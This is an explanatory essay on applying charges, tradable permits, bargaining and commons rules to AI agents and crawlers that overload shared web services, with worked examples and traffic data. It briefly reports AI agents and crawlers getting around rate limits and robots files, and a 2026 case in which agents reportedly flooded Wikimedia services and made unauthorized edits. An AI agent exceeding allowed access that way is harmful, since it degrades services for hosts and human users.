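# Taxes, tradable permits, bargaining and commons rules for populations of AI agents

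## What goes wrong when many agents draw on one resource?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself towards a goal, such as requesting web pages, booking a flight, bidding in an auction or haggling with another agent over a price. Its operator is the person or firm that runs it and for whom it acts. The developer is the firm that trained the underlying model. An operator can run many copies of the same agent at once and can start or stop a copy at little cost. Much of what agents use belongs to someone else, including servers, shared networks and the time of whoever has to read their messages. One agent uses very little of any of these, so the trouble comes from the combined use of many agents.

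Economists and political scientists studied this problem in fisheries, pastures and smoky cities long before software could cause it. They have four standard remedies: a charge on use, a cap with tradable permits, bargaining between the parties, and rules that the users make and enforce themselves. They developed these remedies with people and firms in mind, and whether each one still works when the users are AI agents depends on the details of how it operates.

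### Externalities and open access

An externality is an action's cost or benefit to others that the actor does not take into account. A driver who joins a crowded motorway considers her own delay but not the seconds she adds to everyone behind her. The marginal external cost is the harm that one more unit of use does to everyone else.

A common-pool resource is hard to exclude users from, and what one user takes leaves less for the rest. Fishing grounds fit this definition. So do the servers that deliver Wikipedia articles, because a server busy with one request answers the next one later or not at all. The text of an article does not fit, since a million readers can copy it without using it up. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by Petrillo and Müller from the non-profit foundation that hosts Wikipedia, makes the same distinction between free content and infrastructure that is not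 free.

Under open access, anyone may use a resource and no rule limits how much. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known account of it in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it but bears only a small part of the loss from overgrazing, which all the herdsmen share. Each herdsman therefore profits from adding another animal, and they keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin saw two solutions, private property or coercion to which the users consent.

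Hardin's pasture was open to all, which is unusual for a commons. Villages that shared grazing land often decided who could use it and how many animals each household could bring, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented such arrangements that had lasted for centuries. Hardin later conceded that he should have written of an "unmanaged" commons. His argument applies to open access, and a field that is open to all can later come under village rules.

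Written rules do not determine whether a resource is open access. Wikimedia has usage policies, limits on request rates and a file listing the pages crawlers should leave alone. Petrillo and Müller report that some operators ignore the file and get around the limits, and that the Foundation finds it hard to tell one robot from another. To the extent that such operators can do this without consequence, the servers are open access despite the policies.

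### A shared service in numbers

Suppose that a shared service handles Q requests per second, that sending a request is free, and that each request is worth 10 − Q/100 cents to its sender. The first request on an idle service is worth almost 10 cents. As traffic grows, answers slow down or fail, and each additional request per second lowers the value of every other request by a hundredth of a cent.

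Under open access, agents keep sending requests as long as another one is worth anything. Use grows until the value of each request, 10 − Q/100, reaches zero at Q = 1,000. The service then answers 1,000 requests a second, but the senders' total gain is zero, the same as if the service did not exist.

The total worth of all requests is Q × (10 − Q/100), or 10Q − Q²/100. It peaks at Q = 500, where its slope, 10 − Q/50, is zero. Each request is then worth 5 cents, and all of them together are worth 2,500 cents a second. At this rate, one more request brings its sender about 5 cents, and its marginal external cost is also 5 cents, because it takes 0.01 cent from each of the 500 others. Above 500 requests a second, each additional request takes more from the others than it brings its sender.

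Most real cases lie between a single sender and a free-for-all. Let n independent senders each choose how much to send, taking the others' traffic as given. A sender with q requests a second earns q × (10 − Q/100). Raising q pays until 10 − Q/100 − q/100 = 0, that is, until q = 1,000 − Q. All n senders face this condition, so Q = n × (1,000 − Q), which gives

Q = 1,000·n/(n+1)

and a total gain of 10,000·n/(n+1)² cents a second.

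| Independent senders | Requests per sender | Total requests per second | Worth of one request (cents) | Total gain (cents per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 5 | 2,500 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| 99 | 10 | 990 | 0.1 | 99 |
| Open access | – | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each sender in the group of 99 sends ten requests a second. Those ten requests would lower the value of a request only from 10 cents to 9.9 on an otherwise idle service, which nobody would notice. Together, the 99 senders destroy 96 percent of the value. Restraint by one sender doesn't help much. If one stops, the remaining 98 each send slightly more, so the total falls only from 990 to 989.9 requests a second and the combined gain rises by about one cent.

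The damage grows with n because each sender bears only the crowding on its own requests. A single sender with all the traffic bears all the crowding and stops at 500, while each of 99 senders bears only 1/99 of it. Here n is the number of independent decision-makers, so an operator that steers 99 copies towards the best joint result counts as one sender.

The example is simpler than any real service. Its senders are identical, the host has no costs, and worth falls in a straight line as load rises. A real server may run almost unaffected up to some load and then fail abruptly. Changing these features would change the figures in the table but would not remove the gap between what a sender gains and what everyone loses.

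### Measurements from the web

*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that demand began to grow significantly at the beginning of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons. According to Petrillo and Müller, bandwidth use has since risen by 50 percent, largely because of bots, which are programs that request pages automatically. Bots account for 35 percent of page views and 65 percent of the most expensive traffic.

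The difference between those two shares comes from caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of pages in caching centres around the world. People tend to want pages that others have just read, so a cache can often supply them. Crawlers, the bots that collect pages in bulk, visit any address they find, including pages that hardly anyone reads, and requests for those pages go to the main data centres. The two percentages imply that a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive to serve, though they may not be based on the same count.

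Crawlers can also slow the service for people directly. Many caches make room by removing whatever has gone longest without a request. A crawler that sweeps through a whole site fills such a cache with pages that nobody will want again soon, pushing out the ones readers use. Wildani and Ahmad measured this on one machine at Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*. The share of requests that the cache could answer fell clearly when they included AI crawlers, although they call the effect still relatively limited. They also list more serious problems at other hosts, including slow responses for human users at Fedora, which distributes software packages, and downtime at the social network Diaspora.

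Those examples involve crawlers, but a case involving agents came to light in October 2026. The Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had sent millions of requests to its public interfaces and hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets users search a large public database. The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of that service in May, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), though the link remained unconfirmed, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*. Engineers' notes on Wikimedia Phabricator about a 2026 overload of the query service do support the idea that automated traffic can overload it, since the query timeout rate returned to its baseline after staff restricted the scrapers.

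Estimates of bots' share of web traffic vary widely, but they can all be right because they count different things. In early June 2026, bots made 57.4 percent of the requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network and people 42.6 percent, as PPC Land reported. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Cloudflare's review of the year, present this as a majority of all traffic on the Internet. But Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* defines the measure as requests for HTML pages, which leaves out video streaming, mobile apps and much else. Wildani and Ahmad put the automated share of all traffic on the same network at 32 percent in April. DataDome, a firm that sells protection against bots, found about 26.5 percent on its customers' 75,000 sites in the year to June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot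 test* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive called the data "a bit messy", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Changes over time are also hard to measure. Many operators disguise their bots as people. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) explains that better detection in March 2025 and again in June 2026 led it to reclassify some page views from human to automated. The Foundation discards detailed logs to protect readers' privacy, so it cannot apply the newest method to data more than 90 days old. It therefore gives no year-on-year figure for the decline in human readership.

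A figure from Cloudflare comes closer to the logic of the example. *Making AI search smarter*, by Conroy, reports that more than half of the crawl traffic from bots the company regards as well behaved goes to refetching pages that have not changed. Open access predicts something like this, because senders who use almost no resources of their own on a request will keep sending until the last requests bring them almost no benefit. The evidence is thin. A crawler often has to request a page to learn whether it has changed, so some of this traffic is needed to stay current. Conroy also writes only that the data "suggests" the figure, and Cloudflare sells tools for controlling and charging crawlers.

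Agents account for only part of this load, but vendors blur the distinction between agents and crawlers, which are often much simpler programs that work through addresses and store what they find. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two Meta crawlers, as Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports. Agents that drive a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August but only about 0.7 percent of that quarter's monthly average for all "AI agent" requests. The security firm HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851 percent in a year, Fortune (2026) reported. The base was so low that this traffic "remained a tiny percentage of the total", according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*.

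The crawler figures are still relevant to the overuse argument, which assumes only that senders disregard the harm they do to others, but they don't show how agents would respond to a price, a bargain or a rule. Request counts are also a poor measure of damage. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025), a study of museums, libraries and archives, found that bots disrupted many collections but not all, and that most institutions noticed the bots only when their online presence suffered. Nobody has published a marginal external cost, in cents per request, for any of these sites.

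### The remedies and what they assume

The economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 to correct such harms with taxes. A Pigouvian charge is a price per unit of use equal to the marginal external cost. A sender that pays it has reason to stop when total use reaches the best level, without being told to. Some publishers already try to charge crawlers, though they seldom base the price on marginal external cost.

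Under a cap, an authority fixes total use at, say, 500 requests a second and issues that many allowances, each a right to one unit of use. Holders can trade them, so the allowances end up with the senders who value a request most.

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that parties with clear rights can bargain their way to the best total outcome if transaction costs are low. Those harmed by overuse can pay the overusers to cut back, or the overusers can pay them for permission to continue. Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other parties, reaching an agreement and enforcing it.

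In the remedy Ostrom sets out in *Governing the Commons* (1990), the users decide how much each may take and monitor one another. They punish violations with graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.

Running one more copy of an agent, or sending one more request, costs the operator almost nothing compared with what it may bring in. Human use of the web is limited by the time each click takes. If that time were worth 6 cents per request in the example, use under open access would stop growing at 400 requests a second instead of 1,000. Cheap copies also threaten the assumption that a user is one lasting party whom others can recognise. Per-agent quotas and bans do little if an operator can start more agents or bring banned ones back under new names. Wildani and Ahmad point out that separate instances of a single crawler may already look like separate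 visitors to the network.

Agents are *fast* when they change what they do before the people who set a price, a cap or a rule can notice and respond. This threatens the assumption that the charge or cap fits present conditions. Weinberg observed that bots tend to arrive in bursts, and a charge based on last month's average is too low during a burst and too high after it. Help Net Security reported that growth in the third quarter of 2026 had overtaken capacity plans based on the previous quarter's averages.

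*Numerous* refers to the number of parties that decide independently, which is n in the example. Bargaining relies on low transaction costs, and a large n threatens that assumption. Nine senders form 36 pairs, while 99 form 4,851, and a few who refuse to join can spoil an agreement among the rest. A large n also makes it harder for users to monitor one another, as Ostrom's remedy requires. A thousand copies under one operator are cheap but not numerous in this sense, because the operator can sign one agreement for all of them. A thousand households with one agent each would have to agree separately. A host that sees only the incoming requests may be unable to tell these cases apart.

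## How would a charge on agents' usage work?

In the shared-service example, the marginal external cost is 5 cents at the best total of 500 requests a second, so the Pigouvian charge is 5 cents per request. Agents that pay it keep sending only while a request is worth more than 5 cents, so use stops growing at Q = 500, where 10 − Q/100 = 5, instead of at 1,000.

The same reasoning works for any service that gets worse with crowding. Write v(Q) for the worth of one request when the total is Q, and v′(Q) for the change in that worth as Q rises by one. All requests together are worth Q × v(Q), which peaks where

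v(Q) + Q × v′(Q) = 0

One more request brings its sender v(Q) and changes what everyone else gets by Q × v′(Q), which is negative. Senders who pay a charge t on each request keep sending requests until v(Q) = t, so they stop at the peak if t equals −Q × v′(Q) there.

The Q in that formula is the best total, which may be far from the current one. When the service is overcrowded, at 1,000 requests a second, the marginal external cost is 10 cents. A regulator who measured that cost and set the charge to match would leave the service with no users.

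Large senders should pay a lower charge because they already bear part of the crowding they cause. With n equal senders, the right charge is 5 × (n − 1)/n cents, which comes to 4.95 cents for 99 senders, 4.44 cents for nine and nothing for a sender that has the service to itself. If the lone sender had to pay 5 cents, it would cut its traffic from 500 requests to 250, and a quarter of the gain would disappear. To set the right charge, a host would have to know which requests come from the same operator, and an operator's use of multiple copies of an agent can hide that.

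### Where the money goes

The charge works because sending one more request costs the sender 5 cents. That decision doesn't depend on where the money goes, so use would settle at 500 whether the owner kept it or the government spent it on roads. The exception is a refund that grows with use, because a sender that gets back 5 cents for every request it sends in effect pays no charge.

Paying the revenue to victims in proportion to their losses can do harm, because it gives them less reason to protect themselves. A website that earned 5 cents for every burdensome request would have little reason to improve its cache or offer crawlers a bulk download, and it might add pages to attract more of these requests.

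Who gains from the charge depends on who receives the revenue. Before the charge, the 99 senders in the example gain 99 cents a second in total. With the charge, their requests are worth 2,500 cents a second, but they pay about 2,475 of that and keep 25. The total gain, including the revenue, rises twenty-five-fold, but the senders are worse off. If the regulator returned the money in equal shares, each sender would have about 25 cents a second instead of 1, so users have good reason to oppose a charge until they know where the money will go.

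In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) point out that tax revenue does not reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them. But the government can't move reserved money when needs change. They also argue that a corrective tax often works by being passed on to customers, because the higher price reduces demand for the harmful activity. This is their answer to the common complaint that firms will pass a tax on.

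### Setting a price without knowing the damage

The formula requires a number that nobody has for a real website. Faivre and Cen list this among the main objections to corrective taxes and suggest that a government can deliberately set the rate too low, which limits the distortion and still raises money. The example partly supports this. A charge of 3 cents instead of 5 leaves 700 requests a second and a total gain of 2,100 cents, which is 84 percent of the maximum. But if the server crashed at 600 requests a second rather than slowing gradually, a 3-cent charge would achieve nothing, which is one reason to consider a cap instead.

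William Baumol and Wallace Oates proposed setting a charge by trial and error in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971). The regulator picks a target for total use, sets a price and adjusts it until use meets the target, without having to find out what the use is worth to anyone. Suppose engineers consider 600 requests a second safe. The host charges 2 cents a request and sees 800 requests a second, tries 3 cents and sees 700, and settles at 4 cents, when requests fall to 600.

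A charge also screens out the least valuable requests. Every sender faces the same price, so each drops the requests it values below 4 cents and keeps the rest. The service therefore reaches its target with the smallest total loss of value from dropped requests. Ordering every sender to cut traffic by 40 percent would also bring the total to 600, but it would stop some valuable requests and let some nearly worthless ones through.

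The weakness is that the target is a guess. A host that aimed at 900 requests a second could hit that figure exactly and still lose almost two-thirds of the possible gain. The trials also take time, because the regulator has to wait for senders to react before it can judge a price. That delay is tolerable for factories, but if agents' traffic doubles overnight, the host will still be correcting for last week's traffic. A big operator that understands the procedure can also send fewer requests during the trials to bring the price down.

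An auction avoids the trials. William Vickrey (1961) and Edward Clarke (1971) worked out payment rules under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it won. Suppose a service can answer three requests in the next second. Agent A has two requests, worth 9 and 7 cents to its operator. Agents B, C and D have one each, worth 4, 3 and 1 cents. The three places go to A's two requests and B's one. If A had stayed away, B, C and D would have taken the places and gained 8 cents together. With A there, they gain only B's 4 cents, so A pays the difference, 4 cents. B pays 3 cents because it takes the place that C would have had.

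Each payment is a Pigouvian charge that the auctioneer calculates from the bids. An agent has no reason to misstate what a request is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

The auctioneer still has to decide how many places to sell, which means estimating the damage again if a fourth request would slow down the other three. Human readers don't bid, so the auction doesn't account for the harm to them unless the host sets capacity aside. The bidders can also collude easily. If C agrees to stay out, A and B pay 1 cent each instead of 4 and 3, and they can share the 5 cents they save with C, which would have lost anyway.

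Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, let the payment depend on how things turn out. Their rule for agent i is

payment received = (aᵢ − A) × p(Ω)

where aᵢ is how much the agent does, A is the average over all agents, Ω is an outcome that everyone can observe, and p is a price schedule that the regulator announces in advance. For a shared service, Ω could be the share of requests that fail in a given hour. Suppose the average sender made 100 requests in that hour and the schedule, given the failures, sets the price at −2 cents. A sender that made 150 requests pays 100 cents, and one that made 50 receives 100 cents. Payments above and below the average cancel out, so the scheme needs no budget.

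Senders don't know the price when they act, so they act on what they expect it to be. A sender with private reasons to expect a bad hour also expects a high price and holds back, without having to report what it knows. The regulator sets the price equal to κ × S′(Ω), where Ω is the outcome, S is the value society puts on it, and κ measures how strongly the average action affects it. To set the best fixed tax in the same model, the regulator would also have to know what conditions to expect and how costs and benefits vary across the population. Andrei and Garlappi prove that their scheme does better than such a tax, and as well as any scheme can if information stays private.

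The proof requires each agent to be too small to affect the average or the outcome. Web traffic does not meet this condition, since two Meta crawlers made half of the "AI agent" requests that DataDome counted. The regulator does not have to forecast the damage, but it must be able to observe each agent's actions and must know S, which is how bad each level of failure is. With software, an operator could also earn money by starting idle copies, because a copy that sends nothing is below average and collects a payment.

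### Charging crawlers by the page

The best-known attempt to charge automated visitors for web pages began on 1 July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a private trial in which a site owner sets one price per request for the whole site. The owner then chooses whether to let each crawler in for free, charge it or block it.

A crawler that requests a page with a price on it receives the price and the code 402, "Payment Required", which was reserved long ago in the web's basic protocol but hardly ever used. The crawler can repeat the request with a line accepting the price, and it then receives the page and a confirmation of the charge. To save the extra step, it can state the most it will pay in its first request, and if the site's price is lower, it pays the site's price. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the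 site owner. Crawlers have to sign their requests so that an impostor can't run up a bill in another's name.

Little is known about how well this worked. In their review of the first year, Weiss and colleagues don't report how many crawlers paid or how many left. They count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI firms, but the count starts in 2023, two years before Pay Per Crawl, and they describe licensing as still "largely bespoke". A count of departures would also be hard to interpret, because charging a crawler that has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare has the same effect as blocking it. When a crawler leaves, its operator may have found the price too high, which is the intended effect of a charge, or may have had no way to pay.

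Google's crawler is the most important one and the hardest to charge. According to Weiss and colleagues, Google accounts for about 88 percent of sites' referral visits and uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI features. A publisher who demands payment from that crawler therefore risks disappearing from search results. This dilemma is real, although Cloudflare sells tools that would benefit if Google split the crawler in two.

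A year after the launch, Cloudflare began to move away from payment per page. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare argued that crawls are a poor guide to value, because an AI system may fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it many times and never cite it. Two trials base payment on other units. Publishers can opt in to be paid by the search company Ceramic.ai when their content appears in its results. You.com, another search company, lets agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. No prices were published for either trial.

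Charging for use may be fairer to writers than the older charge per fetch, but it does less to relieve an overloaded server. Under Ceramic.ai's model, a crawler could fetch a page a thousand times without citing it and owe nothing. Cloudflare plans to address wasteful crawling separately, by researching signals that show crawlers when a page has not changed.

Cloudflare's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (2026) describes a way to charge any caller, not only crawlers, for data and software tools as well as web pages. The gateway uses x402, an open protocol named after the HTTP reply code 402. The client requests a resource, and the server replies with the price, the currency it accepts and where to send the money. The client pays and repeats the request with proof of payment, an intermediary checks the proof, and the server delivers the resource. At launch, payment will be in stablecoins,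 digital tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. In July 2026 the gateway was open only to a waiting list.

Support for very small payments and for prices that vary with the work involved both matter for a Pigouvian charge. The harm from one request is probably below a cent on most sites, and conventional payment systems cost too much for sums that small. Cloudflare says x402 can handle fractions of a cent. The gateway is also meant to allow variable prices. Cloudflare's examples include an upload priced at a tenth of a cent plus one cent per megabyte, and image generation priced by the computation it takes. Pay Per Crawl set one price for a whole site, so it charged as much for a page in the cache as for one that had to come from a distant data centre.

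The buyer also needs no account with the seller, since the payment serves as the credential. This gives a price per request an advantage over a quota per agent, because an operator that spreads its traffic over a thousand copies pays the same as one that sends the same traffic from a single copy.

Wikimedia sells high-volume access to its content through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The articles remain free to copy, so these firms pay for delivery. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged AI companies to stop scraping and pay for access.

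In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) see these deals as overdue cost recovery, but also as a risk of enclosure, the historical process in which landowners fenced off common land. They would treat heavy AI use as a privileged commercial activity and put a "commons levy" on it. The dangers they see are secret terms and dependence on a few rich customers who can threaten to leave. They therefore suggest capping the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one company or sector may supply, and they would reserve some of the money for small language editions and contributors.

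Their case is mainly about fairness to volunteers and donors. Whether paid access also reduces crowding depends on whether operators can still scrape the public servers without consequence. If they can, requests there are still free, and only firms that want reliable delivery or a good reputation will pay for the service.

### Is the owner's price a Pigouvian charge?

Suppose the owner of the example service charges whatever brings in the most money. At a price of t cents, agents send 1,000 − 100t requests, so revenue is t × (1,000 − 100t). This is highest at t = 5, which is also the Pigouvian charge. The economist Frank Knight made this argument about toll roads in 1924. When many identical users crowd one another, the road's owner can collect everything they gain from less crowding, so the owner earns the most by setting the toll that leads to the efficient amount of traffic.

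Now suppose any number of agents can download a file without slowing anyone down. The keenest agent would pay almost 10 cents for it, the 500th would pay 5 and the 1,000th nothing. The owner faces the same demand as before, so it charges 5 cents again and earns the same 2,500 cents. But the marginal external cost is now zero, so the best price is zero too. If the file were free, the 1,000 agents would gain 5,000 cents between them. At 5 cents, half of them go without it, and 1,250 cents of that value is lost.

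An observer who sees only the price and the traffic can't tell these two cases apart. Most sites combine both, since their servers are sometimes crowded but any number of agents can read the same text without using it up. A price that is the same at midnight and during a burst of traffic can't be right for both.

The price can be too high if the owner wants a profit, and too low if the owner only wants to break even. If the crowded service costs 900 cents a second to run regardless of traffic, a price of 1 cent per request covers that cost but leaves 900 requests a second, which is far too many. The running costs then use up everything the requests are worth.

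Publishers' arguments suggest that most of them are charging for content and lost readers rather than for load on their servers. The figures in dispute are often ratios of pages taken to visitors sent back. PPC Land reported that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor it referred to a publisher. A publisher could complain that this is a bad exchange even if its servers were idle. These charges may still ease crowding, because any price discourages the least valuable requests, but nobody has chosen them for that purpose.

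### Taxes on tokens

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and developers bill many of their customers by the token. Several recent proposals would tax the number of tokens used, mostly for purposes other than charging for agents' usage. Such a tax would still reach every agent that runs on a commercial model, so it seems like an obvious way to charge for that usage.

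In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) worry that AI could gradually erode the two main things that governments tax, income from work and human consumption. RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* estimates that labour taxes bring in about two-thirds of US federal revenue. Korinek and Lockwood assess token taxes, alongside taxes on robots and computation, as ways to replace the lost revenue. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they advise governments to distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms invest in to produce other things. A tax on a chatbot subscription resembles a sales tax, while a tax on a factory's planning software makes the factory's products more expensive to produce.

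The British think tank IPPR proposed a token tax in August 2026 to "directly trap a portion of the value created by AI models". According to The National, the report's author, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell, expects that a country acting alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage, and that Britain would have to ask American and Chinese developers to submit to constant audits so that it could collect the tax. International cooperation would solve both problems. If it fails, Ansell suggests a tax on unearned profits from AI.

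The US version is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in Congress on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate, and the money would fund public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. Using the higher amount guards against companies that might redefine a token to lower their tax.

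Casar argues for the tax in an interview in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). Many economists would prefer to tax corporate profits, because taxing what businesses use in production discourages efficient production. He replies that profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas AI sales should grow as AI displaces workers, so the revenue would arrive when people need jobs. He also sees slower adoption as a benefit because it gives workers time. He considers the tax practical because, as he wrote in The American Prospect, AI companies already count tokens to bill their largest customers.

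This bill is partly corrective, but the harm it aims to correct is unemployment. Its rate would be the same for an agent that brings down a public database as for one that never acts outside its operator's computer. The Oxford researcher Lucas Irwin, in the abstract of an October 2026 INET Oxford seminar, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, wants governments to capture some of AI's value before wealth and power become too concentrated. He thinks token taxes are easier to enforce than the alternatives because governments can monitor the computing hardware, but he says many technical, economic and legal questions remain open.

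The number of tokens an agent uses is a poor measure of the harm it does to a shared resource. Under a tax of one dollar per million tokens, an agent that fetches one article and writes 50,000 tokens of analysis pays 5 cents for a single request. Another agent that uses a script to check a ticket site 1,000 times, and uses 50 tokens on each result, also pays 5 cents. The second agent puts a thousand times the load on someone else's server for the same tax. A simple crawler that uses no language model pays nothing. None of this counts against token taxes as a source of revenue.

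A token tax could even increase the load. An agent can often make fewer requests by planning its search carefully, but planning uses tokens. If tokens become more expensive while requests stay free, the agent's operator has a reason to have it plan less and fetch more.

Faivre and Cen use electricity to show that a tax's effects depend heavily on its measured base, the quantity being metered and charged. Taxing the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while taxing the capacity it reserves encourages steady, predictable demand. Predictability matters because utilities build for the demand they expect and may spread the cost over other customers if it never comes. To address this problem, Ohio's regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

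Some newer American proposals tie the charge closely to a particular harm. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists, among many options, a token tax, taxes on data centres' electricity and emissions, and a fee on their water. H.R. 10102, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Thomson Reuters, and its sponsor expects it to raise 1.76 billion dollars a year. The bill's rate, though, is a round number rather than an estimate of damage. For an overloaded website, the equivalent charge would be on requests, megabytes or seconds of server time, which the site's host is better placed to meter than a national tax office.

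## How would a cap with tradable allowances work?

A host that can count requests can also cap how many it accepts and let trading among senders set the price. In the shared-service example, the host would issue 500 allowances for each second, and senders would have to surrender one with every request. If allowances traded at 4 cents, senders would want 600, and those left without would offer more. At 6 cents, senders would want only 400, and holders with spare allowances would lower their asking price. The price therefore settles at 5 cents, and both the price and the traffic match those under the Pigouvian charge.

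Trade matters because some requests are worth more than others. Suppose two operators get five allowances each. Operator A has eight requests worth 7 cents each, and operator B has ten worth 3 cents each. Without trade, the requests they send are worth 35 + 15 = 50 cents. If A buys three allowances from B for 5 cents each, each operator gains 6 cents and the total rises to 62. If A had received all ten allowances at the start, it would have used eight and sold B the other two, and the total would still be 62. The initial allocation affects who ends up richer but not which requests go ahead.

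The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that markets could in principle deal with pollution, but his scheme needed a separate market for each polluter and victim. Each market would have only one buyer and one seller, so competition could not set the price. Montgomery (1972) started from this problem in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*. According to Berta's summary in *Fondements théoriques des marchés de permis négociables*, he proved that a market in pollution permits has a competitive equilibrium that meets a given limit at the lowest cost to the polluters. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003), a review of permit markets for air, water and fish, reports that the theorem holds whether the regulator auctions the permits or gives them away. The theorem takes the limit as given, so the regulator still has to work out what the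 limit should be.

### When the regulator misjudges demand

A charge fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap does the reverse. The choice between them makes no difference if the regulator's estimates are right. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which does less harm when the estimates are wrong.

Suppose the host expects the Qth request to be worth 10 − Q/100 cents and sets either a 5-cent charge per request or a cap of 500 requests. Each request then turns out to be worth 2 cents more, or 2 cents less, than expected.

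| Actual worth of a request (cents) | Best use, and its total worth | Under the 5-cent charge | Under the cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − Q/100 | 500 requests, 2,500 cents | 500 requests, 2,500 cents | 500 requests, 2,500 cents |
| 12 − Q/100 | 600 requests, 3,600 cents | 700 requests, 3,500 cents | 500 requests, 3,500 cents |
| 8 − Q/100 | 400 requests, 1,600 cents | 300 requests, 1,500 cents | 500 requests, 1,500 cents |

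When requests are worth more than expected, the charge lets in 100 too many and the cap 100 too few. Either mistake costs 100 cents a second. But if the service fails completely above 600 requests a second, the charge lets in enough traffic to crash it and everyone gets nothing, while the cap still delivers 3,500 cents.

The cap and the charge tie in the table because two slopes happen to be equal. Let b be the amount by which the worth of a request falls with each additional request, and d the amount by which the marginal external cost rises. Both are 0.01 cent in the example. If the host misjudges the worth of a request by s cents, the best total moves by s/(b + d) requests. A cap stays fixed, so it misses the best total by that amount. Under a charge, traffic moves by s/b, which is too far, and the miss is d/b times as large as the cap's. The loss grows with the square of the miss, so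 a charge loses (d/b)² times as much as a cap. The charge would lose nine times as much if d were three times b, and a ninth as much if d were a third of b.

Weitzman's own formula gives the same rule. In the notation used here, the expected advantage of a charge over a cap is

σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

where σ² is the average squared error in the estimate of what a request is worth. He wrote about a desirable good such as clean air, so his "benefits" are the damage that people avoid and his "costs" are the value of the use they give up.

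Websites can have both kinds of slope. If a host pays a fixed price for each gigabyte of bandwidth, the thousandth gigabyte costs as much as the first, so d is zero and a charge equal to that price is right however demand turns out. Near the limit of a server's capacity, a few extra requests can make a slow service fail, and a cap is much safer. Weitzman's example of such a threshold is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

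Errors in estimating the harm favour neither a cap nor a charge, as long as they are unrelated to errors in estimating the value of use. Weitzman found that the case for a cap gets stronger when harm and value rise together. That could easily happen on the web, where a big news event sends human readers and agents to the same pages. The agents' requests are then worth most when they do the most harm, and a fixed charge lets more of them in at that moment.

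The likely size of the error also depends on how similar the senders are. When their needs are unrelated, one operator's busy second offsets another's quiet one, and the host can predict the total fairly well. Weitzman pointed out that senders whose needs rise and fall together behave like a single producer. Agents that run on the same model and follow the same news may behave almost this way.

All of this assumes that the regulator can't revise its decision quickly. Weitzman noted that if it could adjust the price or the cap continuously and users responded at once, the choice between them would have to be made for other reasons. Software comes closer to that condition than factories do, because a host can measure its load and post a new price within a second. *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) models a regulator who changes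 the supply of emission permits in real time through an auction. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that no firm is large enough to move the price.

### Floors, ceilings and two markets that went wrong

A host can combine the two instruments by setting a cap and limiting how far the price of an allowance may move. Suppose it issues 500 allowances, offers extra ones at 6 cents and withdraws some whenever the price falls below 4 cents. If requests are worth 12 − Q/100 cents, the price would reach 7 cents under a plain cap, so the host sells 100 extra allowances at 6 cents and traffic rises to 600, the best total. If requests are worth only 8 − Q/100 cents, the host withdraws 100 allowances to keep the price at 4 cents, and traffic falls to 400, which is the best total in that case. The limits produce the best totals because 6 and 4 cents are the marginal external costs at 600 and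 400 requests. Limits chosen by guesswork would work less well, and a host whose server fails above 600 requests would have to stop selling extra allowances at that point.

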